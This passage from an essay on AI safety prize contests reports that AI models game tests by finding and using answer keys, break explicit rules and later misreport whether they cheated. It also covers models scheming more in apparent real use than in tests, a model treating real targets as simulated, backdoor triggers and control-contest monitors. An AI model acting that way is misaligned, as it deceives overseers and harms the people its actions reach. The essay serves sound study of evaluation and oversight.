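where P_T is how often a model does something in tests and P_D is how often it does it in real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that it will do so at most 10% of the time in use. If the gap is −20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25. Such a model would easily pass a contest's 10% gate and then scheme a quarter of the time.

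They also prove that no single average can reveal the gap between a model's behaviour in apparent tests and in apparent real use. A model that behaves well in every task that looks like a test and badly in every task that looks like real use will average 50% on an equal mix of the two. So will a model that behaves well half the time on both kinds of task, however many tasks the organisers set.

Studies disagree about the size of the gap in actual models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another that found at most small effects in open-weight models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos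 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little or nothing about how much this changed the model's overall behaviour.

Contests that pay for finding faults are much less vulnerable to this problem, because a failure still counts even if the model knew it was being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which covers the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

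In contests that reward good behaviour, organisers could give each system the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that resembles ordinary use, and count the worse result. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit based on this kind of comparison. But they acknowledge that the comparison is impossible when a task exists only as a test, as is typical of competitive benchmarks and specially written attack scenarios. Many contest tasks would also exist only as tests.

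The more reliable solution is to score something other than the model's own good behaviour, such as a software patch or a method for analysing a model's weights, because neither can recognise that it is being tested. This would exclude some of the questions people most want answered, but a sponsor could trust the results more.

### Other objections specific to AI

Goodhart's law affects every prize, but an AI system can find a loophole without the entrant knowing. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a set of UK AISI hacking tests took shortcuts or broke explicit rules. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models said their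 behavior was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Cheating of this kind spoils the measurement in a contest for raw performance, but a safety contest can count it as a failure in its own right, so the organisers learn something from it. To notice it, they need logs of what each system did and a judge who, like DARPA, can change the rules when somebody finds a gap in them.

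A prize for safety may also pay for more capable AI. A method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a tool for finding software flaws can help attackers. Some side effects can be subtler. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that training by OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced covert behaviour in models but made them more aware of their situation. Organisers can limit the problem by giving every team the same model and scoring only the reduction in failures, so that nobody wins by entering a more powerful system, but someone could still use the winning method to build one later. If a method would mainly help attackers, the sponsor shouldn't offer a public prize for it.

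Cost is easier to deal with. Independent researchers often can't afford to run experiments on the leading models, and outsiders usually can't inspect the weights. In 2005, DARPA let teams use government-funded software and test ranges only if every team could have them. A sponsor could apply the same rule to AI models by persuading a company to give all finalists equal access. The sponsor would pay for the computing, as happened in the AI Cyber Challenge. Open-weight models are a cheaper substitute, but if awareness of being tested does affect them less, a contest that used only them might miss the problem in the leading models.

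Some results, such as an attack that works against many companies' models, may be too dangerous to publish. Organisers can send the details privately to the developers and publish them once the flaw is fixed, which is how the AI Cyber Challenge handled newly found flaws. That works poorly for an open-weight model, because its developer can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. For work this sensitive, grants to a few vetted teams would usually be safer than a public prize, though other researchers would lose the chance to check the work or build on it.

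### Delaney's proposals for AI safety prizes

In an essay posted in July 2026, Delaney searches the field for problems with a clear enough goal and considers compute verification the most promising. Compute verification is checking what people are doing with large collections of AI chips, for example to enforce an agreement to limit training. One possible goal is a device that modifies a data centre so that it can run AI models but not train them. A sponsor could pay for a working prototype that meets set standards of cost and quality, or promise in advance to buy a certain number of the devices.

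This proposal is the most like the Grand Challenge, because judges could test a physical device and engineers could specify much of what it should do. But the device is a security product, so besides requiring a successful demonstration, the sponsor would have to pay people to try to defeat it.

Delaney suggests a contest in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users. Teams would use a weak model to build a supervisor for a stronger one that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. To pass, the supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of malicious actions within a fixed computing budget. Organisers could generate new hidden tests for every round. They would also need to limit false alarms, since a supervisor that flagged everything would catch every attack. The main weakness is that a model trained to misbehave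 may do so more obviously than one that developed bad goals by accident.

Interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models, has already had a small prize contest. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model they had deliberately tampered with. Delaney likes such puzzles but warns that the field changes quickly, so a prize for a particular technique could be irrelevant within a year. The essay largely rules out prizes for policy work.

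Delaney is pessimistic about writing a detailed technical prize for alignment, or even for a narrow part of it, and this seems justified. DARPA needed only a finish line and a time limit to specify its goal. The sponsor of an alignment prize would have to say what a system should do in situations nobody has thought of, and then find a test that the system couldn't pass just by recognising that it was being tested.

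One alternative is a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", awarded only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that someone had done so. Delaney doubts that this is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps. The entry formula gives another reason for doubt. Suppose a team thinks it has a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion in ten years' time. Its expected winnings are $1 million, worth about $390,000 today at a 10% annual discount rate. That wouldn't pay even one researcher for ten years. The team would also have to trust the sponsor to have the money a decade later, and Delaney stresses the need for a fund with very little risk of bankruptcy.

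Smaller awards could go to the best safety papers at major conferences each year. Delaney suggests limiting them to people outside the leading AI companies, because outsiders are more likely to care about the cash. Delaney also thinks advanced AI might eventually help with the judging.

In replies to Delaney, a commenter called Austin argued that sponsors overestimate the importance of a large purse. Austin thought it mattered more to seek out entrants, make it easy for them to take part and give them quick feedback. He preferred a "Nobel prize for AI safety" whose main reward would be prestige. Another commenter, Chris Leong, replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige. DARPA did some recruiting itself when it held a networking session at an August 2004 conference to help people interested in the second race form teams.

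Another reader proposed a "rolling hindsight" prize to address the delay in finding out whether safety work was useful. It would cover work done over ten years, and ten juries would judge each year's work, one in each of the following ten years. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in the year it was judging, so the 100 awards would cost $1 billion over about two decades. Later juries could reward work that earlier ones had overlooked. The organizers would not have to specify a solution in advance, but researchers would have to guess what juries might value years later, and those who needed money up front would still need a grant.
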